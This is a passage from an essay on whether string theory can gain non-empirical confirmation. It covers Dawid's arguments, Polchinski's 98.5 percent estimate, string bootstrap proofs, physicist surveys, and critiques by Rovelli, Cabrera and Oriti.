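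Loop quantum gravity doesn't try to explain the other forces, so anyone who requires a unified theory will exclude it. Its supporters, in turn, require that a theory not presuppose a fixed background spacetime, and the usual formulation of string theory does not meet that requirement. *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, observes that many of the arguments between the two camps seem to be about what a proper theory of quantum gravity has to do. The historian Jeroen van Dongen reports in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) that Carlo Rovelli and Lee Smolin, two leading loop theorists, say the no alternatives and meta-inductive arguments work just as well for their theory.

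Polchinski objects that many of string theory's rivals violate Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. Experiments have confirmed this principle very accurately, so violating it is a good reason to exclude a theory, but not all the rivals violate it. There is less support for requiring a theory to unify all the forces. Physicists have unified forces before, but gravity may be different. Anyone who doubts that the right theory unifies all the forces must doubt string theory at least as much, even if it is the only possible unified theory.

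It is also unclear whether string theory itself meets the requirement. Its equations have an enormous number of solutions, each with its own particles and forces, and physicists often use 10<sup>500</sup> as a placeholder for the number. 4gravitons describes making sure that the theory can reproduce realistic particle physics as an ongoing technical challenge. If string theorists can count on future work to meet this challenge, supporters of rival theories can reasonably ask for the same patience.

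Van Dongen adds that social conditions can produce a lack of alternatives. Referees tend to reward proposals that reflect their own opinions, and centralised funding competitions push physicists toward the same standards. Dissenting approaches then struggle, no matter how many theories are possible. At the Strings 2018 conference in Okinawa, the audience asked more questions about string theory's connection with experiment than about any other topic, and most people submitted their questions anonymously. The leading physicists on stage denied that the matter worried them, and nobody followed up.

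One conference session doesn't show that anyone suppressed a rival theory, and social pressure hasn't always favoured string theory. Van Dongen notes that in 1970 the American laboratory Fermilab dismissed all but one member of its new theory group after the group drifted from experiment toward an early form of string theory. But the criticism does make the failed search for rival theories weaker evidence.

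### Gravity and black hole entropy

String theory began as a theory of the strong force. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote a formula for the scattering of strongly interacting particles, and physicists soon realised that it described vibrating strings. The theory also contained a massless particle with two units of spin, which nobody had seen in experiments on the strong force. In 1974 theorists recognised that this particle had the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity. By then quantum chromodynamics was replacing string theory as the explanation of the strong force.

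This fits Dawid's definition of an unexpected explanation, since nobody had been trying to explain gravity. However, the theory failed at the problem physicists had built it to solve. Polchinski points to a later discovery that partly redeems the original idea, which is that some theories of the same general type as quantum chromodynamics are equivalent to string theories with gravity. Physicists call this equivalence a duality.

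String theory's massless particle with two units of spin and its recovery of Einstein's equations for gravity also count as one surprise, because the second had to follow from the first. Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024) note in *Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* that general relativity is the only theory of such particles that satisfies some basic principles.

In *Memories of a Theoretical Physicist* (2017), Polchinski recalls further discoveries in the autumn of 1984. Theorists found a new way to avoid a mathematical inconsistency, a promising new version of string theory, and suitable shapes for the extra dimensions of space that the theory requires. Together these discoveries closely connected string theory with the standard model. Some theorists were already hoping for a unified theory by then, so it is less clear that this success was unexpected.

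The other standard example is black hole entropy. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole has an entropy S proportional to the area A of its surface:

$$S=\frac{A}{4\,l_P^2}$$

Ordinary matter with entropy S has e<sup>S</sup> microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. But general relativity gives a black hole almost no internal structure, so nobody knew what its arrangements could be. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count them for a special class of black holes, and their answer agreed with the Bekenstein-Hawking entropy formula. Polchinski stresses that this puzzle was decades old and, for string theory, "far from its original motivation".

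Van Dongen points out that the calculation counts arrangements of D-branes, surfaces on which strings can end, with gravity turned off. Without gravity there is no black hole, so physicists have to argue that the number of arrangements stays the same as gravity becomes stronger. Supersymmetry gives a good reason to think it does for the black holes that Strominger and Vafa studied, but that reason doesn't extend to ordinary black holes. Van Dongen asks whether the agreement could be a mathematical accident, and Smolin takes that possibility seriously.

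An accident seems unlikely when the numbers match so well, but the common-root objection is more serious. Any consistent quantum theory of gravity should give black holes the right entropy, so a theory that succeeds with gravity will probably get the entropy right too. Loop quantum gravity also yields an entropy proportional to area, though its standard calculation gives the factor of one quarter only with a suitable choice of a free constant. The result is a good reason to take string theory seriously, but weak evidence that it has few rivals. The agreement is also between two calculations, since nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

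### The standard model as a precedent

Dawid calls the comparison between string theory and the standard model "particularly tricky" because physicists understand string theory much less well. He therefore thinks it needs all three arguments.

Enrico Fermi's early theory of the weak force is probably the best precedent. Polchinski explains that its basic constant, like Newton's, has the units of an area, so it also led to infinities at short distances. Theorists used this clue to predict the W, Z and Higgs particles, along with most of their properties, before experiments gave any direct sign of them. But Fermi's constant corresponds to a distance of about 7 × 10<sup>−17</sup> cm, which colliders have now reached, while the Planck length is more than 10<sup>16</sup> times smaller.

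Polchinski accepts that this gap is vastly larger than any theorists have crossed, but hopes that better theories make a larger leap possible. But success across small gaps is weak evidence for success across such a large one, which leaves much more room for unknown physics. The LHC's failure to find superpartners is reason for caution even about predictions over a far smaller range.

Van Dongen also questions whether general relativity belongs in the record. Einstein tested his ideas against the known motion of Mercury while he was still developing the theory, and physicists were discussing other theories of gravity at the time. His later search for a unified field theory of gravity and electromagnetism is more like string theory. He spent many years on it, guided mainly by mathematical simplicity, and failed. In 1933 he announced that the simplest equations for objects called semivectors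 could explain why there are two particles, the electron and the proton, with opposite charges and different masses. The result turned out to be spurious.

Einstein often defended this approach by citing his success with general relativity, but van Dongen argues that he exaggerated how much of that success came from mathematics. Few physicists shared Einstein's confidence in the unified field theory, so Dawid could fairly leave it out of the record. The episode still shows how a scientist can misremember a past success in a way that supports a current project.

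Van Dongen's broader criticism draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists choose theories by weighing values such as simplicity and agreement with experiment, not by following formal rules. They weigh these values much as people weigh moral ones, and their training affects the result. Van Dongen concludes that string theorists and their critics disagree about what it means to be a proper physicist, and that confirmation theory is unlikely to settle the dispute. This may be right about how physicists behave, but some of them could still be weighing the evidence badly, which leaves open how much the evidence supports string theory.

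### Polchinski's 98.5 percent

Polchinski (2016), in *Why trust a theory?*, gives string theory a 98.5 percent chance of being correct. (The 2015 paper has a different figure, 94 percent, for the existence of a multiverse.) The estimate rests on six achievements:

- String theory removes the infinities that gravity causes at short distances.
- General principles completely fix its equations.
- It derives the forces from the geometry of extra dimensions.
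- It revealed the duality between theories with and without gravity.
- It helps to explain the entropy and evaporation of black holes.
- It probably implies a multiverse, which could explain why empty space has a small but nonzero energy.

Polchinski treats each achievement as doubling the odds that string theory is correct. Six doublings from even odds give 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 percent. The result depends heavily on the starting probability and on whether the achievements are independent.

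| Starting probability | Six independent achievements | Only three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% | 89% |
| 10% | 88% | 47% |
| 2.5% | 62% | 17% |

The lowest starting probability, one in 40, is what Dawid and Wells assumed for theories that look as promising as supersymmetry. There are good reasons to doubt that all six achievements are independent. Polchinski writes that black hole puzzles largely drove the discovery of the duality, that the theory's uniqueness forces it to have extra dimensions, and that the multiverse arises from the many possible shapes of those dimensions. The factor of two is also a convenient choice, and nobody has estimated how likely each achievement would be if string theory were wrong.

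Rovelli called the figure "clearly nonsense" in a passage quoted in the blog post *physics quote of day* (2019). Polchinski's own estimate was higher, "something over 3 sigma", which is more than 99.7 percent, but he considered such numbers a distraction from the physics. He also denied that string theory had met the standard for a discovery, because nobody knows its full form.

### Deriving strings from general principles

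A proof that no other theory is possible would be much better evidence than a failed search. Some recent "bootstrap" calculations are steps in this direction. They start from general principles and ask which scattering amplitudes are possible. An amplitude is a formula that gives the probability of each way in which particles can scatter. Veneziano's formula is the standard example:

$$A(s,t)=\frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(-t)}{\Gamma(-s-t)}$$

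Here s is the square of the collision energy and −t is the square of the momentum that the particles exchange, both in units set by the string. The function Γ extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The amplitude becomes infinite at s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each of these values corresponds to a possible vibration of the string. The strength of the nth infinity is

$$R(n,t)=\frac{(t+1)(t+2)\cdots(t+n)}{n!}$$

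which is zero at t = −1, −2, and so on down to −n.

In 2024 Cheung, Hillman and Remmen proved that Veneziano's amplitude is the only one that meets a set of conditions, including that it fall very rapidly at high energies. When they required only that the amplitude vanish at high energies, a three-parameter family remained.

Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, used conditions that assume less about strings. They considered only the leading approximation for weak interactions, known as tree level, and required the amplitude to respect relativity and some other basic principles. They also made two special assumptions:

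- Ultrasoftness means that the amplitude falls off with energy at a rate that increases without limit as the exchanged momentum grows. Veneziano's amplitude varies roughly as s<sup>t</sup>, so it falls as 1/s<sup>5</sup> at t = −5 and as 1/s<sup>50</sup> at t = −50.
- Minimal zeros means that R is zero only where consistency requires it to be.

Cheung and colleagues first show that consistency forces R to have zeros at particular values of t when n is large. Ultrasoftness makes the number of required zeros infinite. If R has no other zeros, it must be a product of simple factors like the one above. The squared masses of the particles must then be evenly spaced and rise in step with their spin, as they do for a string. Veneziano's amplitude is the only one with this pattern that is soft enough.

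The proof excludes many rivals by assumption. It assumes ultrasoftness, which quantum field theories lack, so it gives no reason to reject asymptotic safety. Cheung and colleagues call minimal zeros their "least conservative condition" and acknowledge that additional zeros would not be inconsistent. *Bootstrapping Fermionic Veneziano Amplitudes from Regge Zeros* (2026) extends the approach to fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026) reaches uniqueness by a different route, but needs "some additional stringy input".

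Without such input, the string amplitude can come very close to a minimum without being the minimum, as Wan, Wang and Zhou (2026) found in *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap*. They looked for the amplitude with the smallest value of a certain low-energy quantity while holding others fixed. In their tightest calculation, the string value was only about 0.0001 above the minimum, which suggested that string theory might be the exact minimum. But they then constructed two other amplitudes with even smaller values and proved that both satisfy the general conditions in four to ten dimensions. The string amplitude became the unique minimum only when they also required the amplitude to fall exponentially at high energies, a condition they based on a known relation between string amplitudes.

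Most of these results are about open strings, which have two ends, whereas gravity comes from closed strings, which form loops. In *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (2024), Cheung, Hillman and Remmen remarked that physicists understood much less about whether the closed-string amplitude is unique. Cheung and colleagues' 2025 proof covers the closed-string amplitude, with the same two special assumptions. *A Dispersive Bootstrap for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude* (2026) takes another approach. The graviton obstructs the usual argument in this approach, and recovering the exact string values requires two further assumptions.

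The proofs do bear on the number of rivals, because they identify properties a rival would need. A rival with a tree-level amplitude of the kind Cheung and colleagues studied must violate ultrasoftness or have extra zeros. But almost all the results concern collisions involving only four particles, whereas a full theory has to describe collisions involving any number, as well as strong interactions. For the same reason, Wan and colleagues' two amplitudes may not belong to any complete rival theory.

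The proofs also support string theory only as far as physicists have independent reasons to accept their assumptions. Anyone who doubts string theory can doubt those assumptions rather than accept the conclusion. Cheung told Physics World that the 2024 work could not verify string theory.

### What physicists think and do

Recent surveys suggest that most physicists do not regard string theory as the only serious option. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi 2025) reports answers from 85 of the 151 people registered for a 2024 conference on black holes. String theory was the most popular approach to quantum gravity, with 21 percent, compared with 19 percent for the other quantum approaches combined. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues 2026), conducted in 2025 with 1,675 participants drawn from readers of *Physics Magazine*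 and members of the American Physical Society, included a similar question.

| Best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No opinion | 28.7% |
| String theory | 18.9% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 17.7% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 12.7% |
| Other | 11.5% |
| Asymptotic safety | 5.3% |
| Three other named approaches | 5.1% |

Almost as many respondents denied that gravity is quantum as chose string theory. Those who denied it rejected the problem that string theory is meant to solve. Respondents who chose string theory were also more likely to think that information escapes from black holes in the radiation Hawking predicted. In total, 172 respondents gave both answers, compared with about 96 expected if the answers were unrelated.

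The survey was open to anyone who saw it, and many respondents were not specialists, so it is a poor guide to expert opinion. Respondents were also asked to choose the best candidate, but not to say how likely it was to be right. Someone who chose string theory could therefore think it less likely to be right than someone who chose nothing.

The blog 4gravitons argues that the debate rests on a mistaken view of how string theorists work. According to the blog, string theory doesn't need non-empirical confirmation because "almost no-one is assuming string theory is true". Most string theorists use the theory to relate quantum field theories to one another and to find new ones, and this work would be valuable even if the world contained no strings. Only a minority try to connect the theory with known particles, and they still look to experiment for confirmation.

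This may be true of most research papers, but Polchinski defended a high probability for string theory and regarded such estimates as a guide to where to put effort. The blog's description also creates a problem for the no alternatives argument. If most string theorists are not trying to find the correct theory of gravity, then over decades of work they have searched for rivals much less than the size of the field suggests.

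## Whether this is confirmation or only a reason to pursue a theory

A physicist can work on string theory for years without believing that it describes the world. The lack of rivals and the unexpected explanations may show only that the theory is worth pursuing. Critics often mix this objection with two others, that "confirmation" is a misleading word and that trust in an untested theory harms research. The three need separate answers because a better word, for example, would not address the worry that nobody is looking for rivals.

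### The word "confirmation"

Ellis and Silk (2014), two physicists writing in *Nature*, applauded Dawid and the cosmologist Sean Carroll for raising the problem of untested theories, but said that both had made a philosophical case for weakening the requirement that theories be testable. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* reports that Ellis and Silk accused supporters of string theory and the multiverse of "moving the goalposts" and wanted only testable theories to be called science.

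This doesn't describe Dawid's view of string theory very well, because he assumes that physicists will be able to test the theory one day. But the word "confirmation" makes him easy to misread. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, points out that in Bayesian usage, seeing a Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus "confirms" that most Londoners are Chinese. To scientists and everyone else, the word means evidence strong enough to rely on. Rovelli complains that some string theorists were all too happy to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation, and that Dawid did little to clear up the confusion.

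Rovelli agrees that scientists have always trusted some theories before testing them. Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before its predictions surpassed Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone had seen the Sun bend starlight. Rovelli calls this "preliminary appraisal" and distinguishes it from validation, which makes a theory reliable enough for the whole scientific community to accept. He argues that we entrust our lives to Newtonian mechanics every day, but that no sensible person would do the same with a prediction of string theory. He thinks only empirical evidence can validate a theory, because people are blinded by their beliefs and pile up arguments for them.

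Dawid replies that "non-empirical confirmation does not mean conclusive confirmation". Philosophers who see "confirmation" in a paper's title will also know to expect a Bayesian framework. That is a good reason to use the word among philosophers, but a weaker one when physicists are also reading. The Piccadilly example does not undermine the account itself, because Dawid requires significant confirmation, not just any rise in probability.

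Beyond his complaint about vocabulary, Rovelli thinks a continuous scale of probabilities hides the divide between established and tentative theories. But he uses that scale himself when he argues that the missing superpartners count against string theory. He reasons that if finding them would have made the theory more probable, not finding them must have made it less probable.

That is correct, but Rovelli also says the fall was dramatic, and whether it was depends on how firmly string theory predicted the discovery. Suppose a physicist thought string theory had a 50 percent chance of being right, and that the LHC had a 30 percent chance of finding superpartners if the theory was right and a 5 percent chance if it was wrong. The failure to find them would lower the theory's probability to about 42 percent. If the theory had instead made the discovery 95 percent likely, its probability would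 fall to 5 percent.

Ellis later wrote in the journal Inference that non-empirical confirmation is a philosophical argument, not a physical one. Dawid replied in a 2017 letter to the journal, using the supernova measurements as an example. He argued that everyone regards the judgement that nothing else explains those measurements as part of physics, and he saw no reason to call the same kind of judgement philosophy when there are no data.

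Ellis replied that Dawid "makes a good case" that a theory can gain support before anyone has made observations, and gave gravitational waves as an example. He still had a reservation about the multiverse, where Dawid had admitted that nobody can fully test the method.

The two may agree less than this friendly exchange suggests. Ellis wrote of support on "purely theoretical grounds", but Dawid's letter had said the reasons are not purely theoretical, because they rest on observations about research. Gravitational waves are also a poor example of Dawid's method, since general relativity predicts them and had already passed other tests.

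Dawid, Ellis and Rovelli agree that a theory ultimately needs empirical tests. They could settle the dispute over the word "confirmation" by using another one. But Dawid also claims in his letter that non-empirical confirmation can produce "a fairly high degree of trust" by itself, which would be just as controversial if he used a different word.

### Cabrera's case for pursuit

Cabrera (2018), in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, argues that participants in the debate confuse whether to believe a theory with whether to work on it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan called the second question the "context of pursuit". Philosophers have studied it much less than the first and have no widely accepted account of it. Cabrera thinks this explains why the argument over string theory is so heated. For instance, saying that physicists "trust" the theory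 can mean that they think it is probably right or that they think it is promising.

The standards for believing a theory differ from those for pursuing it. A scientist can't rationally believe ten theories that contradict one another, but can reasonably work on all ten to find out which is right. Scientists can also pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.

Cabrera considers the objection that whether a theory is worth pursuing must still depend on its probability of being true. In a simple version of the objection, that probability must exceed some threshold, perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Cabrera answers that scientists rightly pursue theories they know to be false. For example, they learn from a model of how oceans absorb heat in which the ocean is infinitely deep. The decision to pursue a theory also depends on practical matters that don't affect whether it is true, such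 as what the research costs and whether it will produce mathematics that is useful elsewhere.

Cabrera therefore recasts Dawid's three arguments as reasons for pursuit:

- If a theory is the only available explanation of something, it makes sense to keep working on it. This holds even if there are one or two rivals, because scientists can pursue those as well.
- If a theory resembles earlier successes, scientists may understand it faster and find it cheaper to develop. Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system was useful in this way.
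- If a theory explains many things, it offers more of what scientists want, whether or not it is more probable.

For the last point, Cabrera compares Newton's theory of gravity with the bare combination of Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws. Newton's theory entails the combination, so it cannot be more probable. Scientists nevertheless prefer Newton's theory because it covers more. (Strictly, it entails only close approximations to the older laws, but the point about probability still holds.)

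This comparison is a good objection to the claim that broad theories are more probable than narrow ones. It doesn't refute Dawid, who compares a single theory's probability before and after scientists discover that it solves further problems. Learning that Newton's theory also explains the tides could raise its probability from 30 to 60 percent, as long as everything it entails is by then at least 60 percent probable.

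The charge of confusion doesn't fit Dawid very well either. By Cabrera's own account, Dawid said at a 2015 workshop in Munich that the arguments are "reasons to believe" and not just reasons to pursue. Cabrera also accepts the proof that a failed search can raise a theory's probability, and doubts only that such a failure can usually justify full belief or provide knowledge, which Dawid doesn't claim. The same observation can make a theory somewhat more probable and much more worth pursuing, so Cabrera's version of the arguments is compatible with Dawid's.

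Another reason Cabrera prefers the pursuit version is that few string theorists would say their unfinished theory gives a true picture of the world. Cabrera reads even Polchinski's figure of 98.5 percent as mainly a way of saying that there is fascinating physics to explore. That reading is strained, because Polchinski's own estimate was even higher than that.

String theorists do now talk more like Cabrera. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid observes that they often defend their work as worth pursuing instead of stressing that the theory may be correct. He attributes this to caution after the overconfidence of the 1990s, and thinks the case for the theory's viability looks no weaker than it did 25 years ago.

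### Dawid's two replies and Bohr's atom

Dawid had already answered the suggestion that scientists assess untested theories only to decide what to work on. He accepts that many good reasons for choosing a project have nothing to do with whether the theory is viable. A young physicist may join the most popular programme to improve her job prospects, or a small one in the hope of leading it. Researchers may do best to finish developing an existing theory, or to start afresh and escape worn-out ways of thinking.

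These reasons often conflict. More importantly, they settle which theory to work on only if the available theories are about equally promising. If one theory is much more likely to be viable than another, a physicist who ignores the difference may spend a career on the wrong one. Dawid concludes that the strongest reasons for working on a theory are reasons to think it viable.

Dawid's other reply is that fundamental physicists want to know what the world is like, whereas medical researchers may care about a hypothesis only because it could lead to a cure. It is worth knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody ever proves it. Likewise, if string theory is probably viable, that is worth knowing now, especially since a conclusive test may be more than a generation away.

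Bohr's model of the atom is a good test of both replies. Bohr let electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, without losing energy. But the model also relied on classical physics, according to which a circling electron radiates energy and spirals inward. Norton (2025) concludes that the model is inconsistent and so cannot be true. Yet it organised a large collection of facts about atoms and the light they emit, and eventually led to modern quantum theory. (Cabrera notes that another philosopher, Peter Vickers, finds the inconsistency only in later versions of the model.)

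Dawid's notion of viability deals with part of the problem. A false model can still be viable within a narrow range, as Bohr's model was for the main colours of light that hydrogen emits. The same may be true of the infinitely deep ocean. Cabrera's examples therefore count more against tying pursuit to a theory's truth than against tying it to viability. But physicists wanted a theory of all atoms, and Bohr's model failed badly for helium, the next simplest atom. A physicist could have been right to work on the model even while nearly certain that it was not viable in that larger range.

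Suppose a physicist can work on either of two theories with equal effort. One has a 20 percent chance of being viable but won't lead to a viable successor if it fails. The other is certainly wrong as it stands but has a 40 percent chance of leading to one. If she wants to end up with a viable theory, she should choose the second.

Her choice does rest on a judgement of likelihood, as Dawid says it must in his first reply. But she judges it likely that the work will lead to a good theory, not that the present theory is good. Unexpected explanations could raise the 40 percent figure without giving the present theory any chance of being viable. Sakurai used them in much this way for his theory of the strong force. So the first reply shows that pursuit isn't only a matter of strategy, but it doesn't show that the reasons for pursuing a theory are usually reasons to think it viable.

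The second reply is stronger. It would have been valuable to know in 1913 that Bohr's model was probably not viable for all atoms, even though this was no reason to drop it. A theory can therefore be worth working on even if it is probably not viable, and physicists can want to know both how probable it is and whether to pursue it. This supports Cabrera's distinction, but it also means that an account of pursuit cannot replace an account of probability.

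The second reply still doesn't show that non-empirical arguments can provide the knowledge in question. Scientists accept that an impact killed the dinosaurs because they have found physical traces of it, including a crater and an unusual layer of rock. The example shows that a probable conclusion is worth having, but the evidence for it is empirical. Defenders of string theory need a separate argument that the evidence for their theory is strong enough.

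### How trust in a theory can shrink the search

Most of the prominent critics agree that string theory is worth pursuing. Rovelli has said so, and Cabrera notes that Lee Smolin mainly objects to how much attention it gets. Ritson (2021) recounts in *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-empirical Physics* that Peter Woit objects to pursuing string theory to the exclusion of other approaches. These critics are concerned with how physicists divide their effort, which also matters for Dawid's account because it affects how much a failed search for alternatives can show.

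In *No alternative to proliferation*, Daniele Oriti, who works on quantum gravity, defends a "principle of proliferation", which says that scientists should build as many alternatives to the leading theory as they can and test the whole set instead of one theory at a time. Tolerating rivals isn't enough, he argues, because an undeveloped rival can't challenge anything. Oriti takes the principle from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and traces it back to Mill, who warned that people hold an unchallenged view as a dogma, even if it is true. Rivals can also suggest experiments that nobody would have thought of otherwise.

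Individual scientists may still be stubborn about a favourite theory. Oriti thinks a field needs such people, as long as others are developing alternatives.

Oriti doubts that any theory has ever literally lacked alternatives before it was tested, because someone has always proposed another idea, even if only in outline. When physicists say there are no alternatives, they usually mean that none is as well developed, or that none meets their requirements. But a theory with hundreds of people working on it will naturally be better developed than one with five. Oriti suggests that a fairer comparison might adjust each theory's progress for the people, time and money devoted to it.

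Once physicists announce that there is no alternative, fewer of them may look for one. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a theory has a 20 percent chance of having no rivals, in which case it is certain to be viable. Otherwise it has nine rivals and a 10 percent chance of being viable. Its overall chance of being viable is then 28 percent. Now suppose 50 physicists spend a decade searching for rivals and, if rivals exist, each independently has a 2 percent chance of finding one. If all 50 fail, the theory's chance of being viable rises to 47 percent.

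Impressed by this result, 40 of the searchers switch to working on the theory itself. The table compares what a second decade without a rival would mean after this switch with what it would mean if everyone had kept searching.

| Searchers in the second decade | Chance of finding a rival, if any exist | The theory's probability if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 69% |
| 10 | 18% | 51% |

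The smaller search adds only 4 percentage points, where the larger one would have added 22. Someone who knows only that twenty years have passed without a rival may assume that the search stayed large, and so arrive at 69 percent instead of 51. The smaller search also makes the field much less likely to find the right theory if this one is wrong. Bayes' theorem still gives the correct answer to anyone who knows how many people were searching, but physicists can count years more easily than serious attempts.

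Oriti goes further and says that the argument's only effect is to strengthen an existing consensus. In one example, scientists encounter a new phenomenon and somebody proposes the first explanation, usually a small extension of the accepted theory. This explanation has no rivals yet, so the argument seems to support it simply for being first. When a second explanation appears, the first loses support before anyone has tested either.

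Oriti anticipates the obvious answer that the argument requires a long search, which a new explanation hasn't had. The loss of support also seems reasonable. A detective with one suspect should become less sure on learning that someone else had the same motive and opportunity, even before checking either alibi. But the example shows that "no alternatives" means very little without a description of the search.

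### Dawid's reply to three criticisms

In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2022), Dawid defends the account by arguing that it can be set up coherently, that it discriminates well enough between theories to be a useful sign of viability, and that it favours work on alternatives instead of suppressing them.

Oriti gives a reason to doubt the no-alternatives argument. Before scientists can say that a theory has no alternatives, they must have judged the other candidates and rejected them. Oriti concludes that the argument only restates the result of that assessment, and that attention should go to the criteria behind it.

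The objection is right about the criteria, but that doesn't make the argument circular. Suppose physicists agree in advance that a theory of gravity must avoid infinities and agree with general relativity at large distances. They then examine twelve proposals and find that only one meets both requirements. The requirements alone didn't determine how many proposals would pass, so the result is new information. It would be much less informative if the physicists had dropped seven proposals because hardly anyone was working on them.

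Rovelli questions whether the account discriminates between theories. He writes that any theory has "no alternatives" under suitable assumptions, and gives the competing claims for string theory and loop quantum gravity as an example. If proponents of every theory can use the argument, it isn't evidence for any of them.

A defender can answer that only some assumptions are legitimate. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid rejected the no alternatives arguments for MOND on that ground.

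This answer is harder to apply to string theory and loop quantum gravity, because physicists still disagree about which requirements are legitimate. If the two theories predict different results for experiments at the Planck scale, they cannot both be viable there, so they cannot both have a 70 percent chance of being viable. At least one side must be relying too heavily on its assumptions.

Dawid's third point, in response to the worry about research, is that treating a failed search as evidence gives physicists another reason to look for rival theories. If a failed search had no value as evidence, they could still look in the hope of finding a better theory, but they would learn nothing about their own theory if they found none. On Dawid's account, they would learn more about it the more seriously they searched. In the example, the theory's supporters would gain most from a failed search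 if all 50 people kept looking.

This is a good answer to the charge that Dawid's account recommends neglecting rival theories. In practice it brings him close to Oriti, who says scientists should respond to a lack of alternatives by trying to develop more. They still disagree about what scientists may conclude when a serious search finds none. Oriti thinks the purpose of assessing a theory is to challenge trust in it, not to supply reasons for trust. But surviving a challenge that could have succeeded is normally a reason to trust a theory more, so it is hard to challenge theories without sometimes supplying such reasons.

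The account gives physicists a reason to support rivals, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Supporters of the leading theory can cite decades without a rival even if few people were looking for one. Training people and developing methods for a rival programme takes years, so a field that has let its alternatives lapse can't quickly make up for the missing search. Physicists who want to rely on the no alternatives argument later would have to support the search now, including work on theories they expect to fail.
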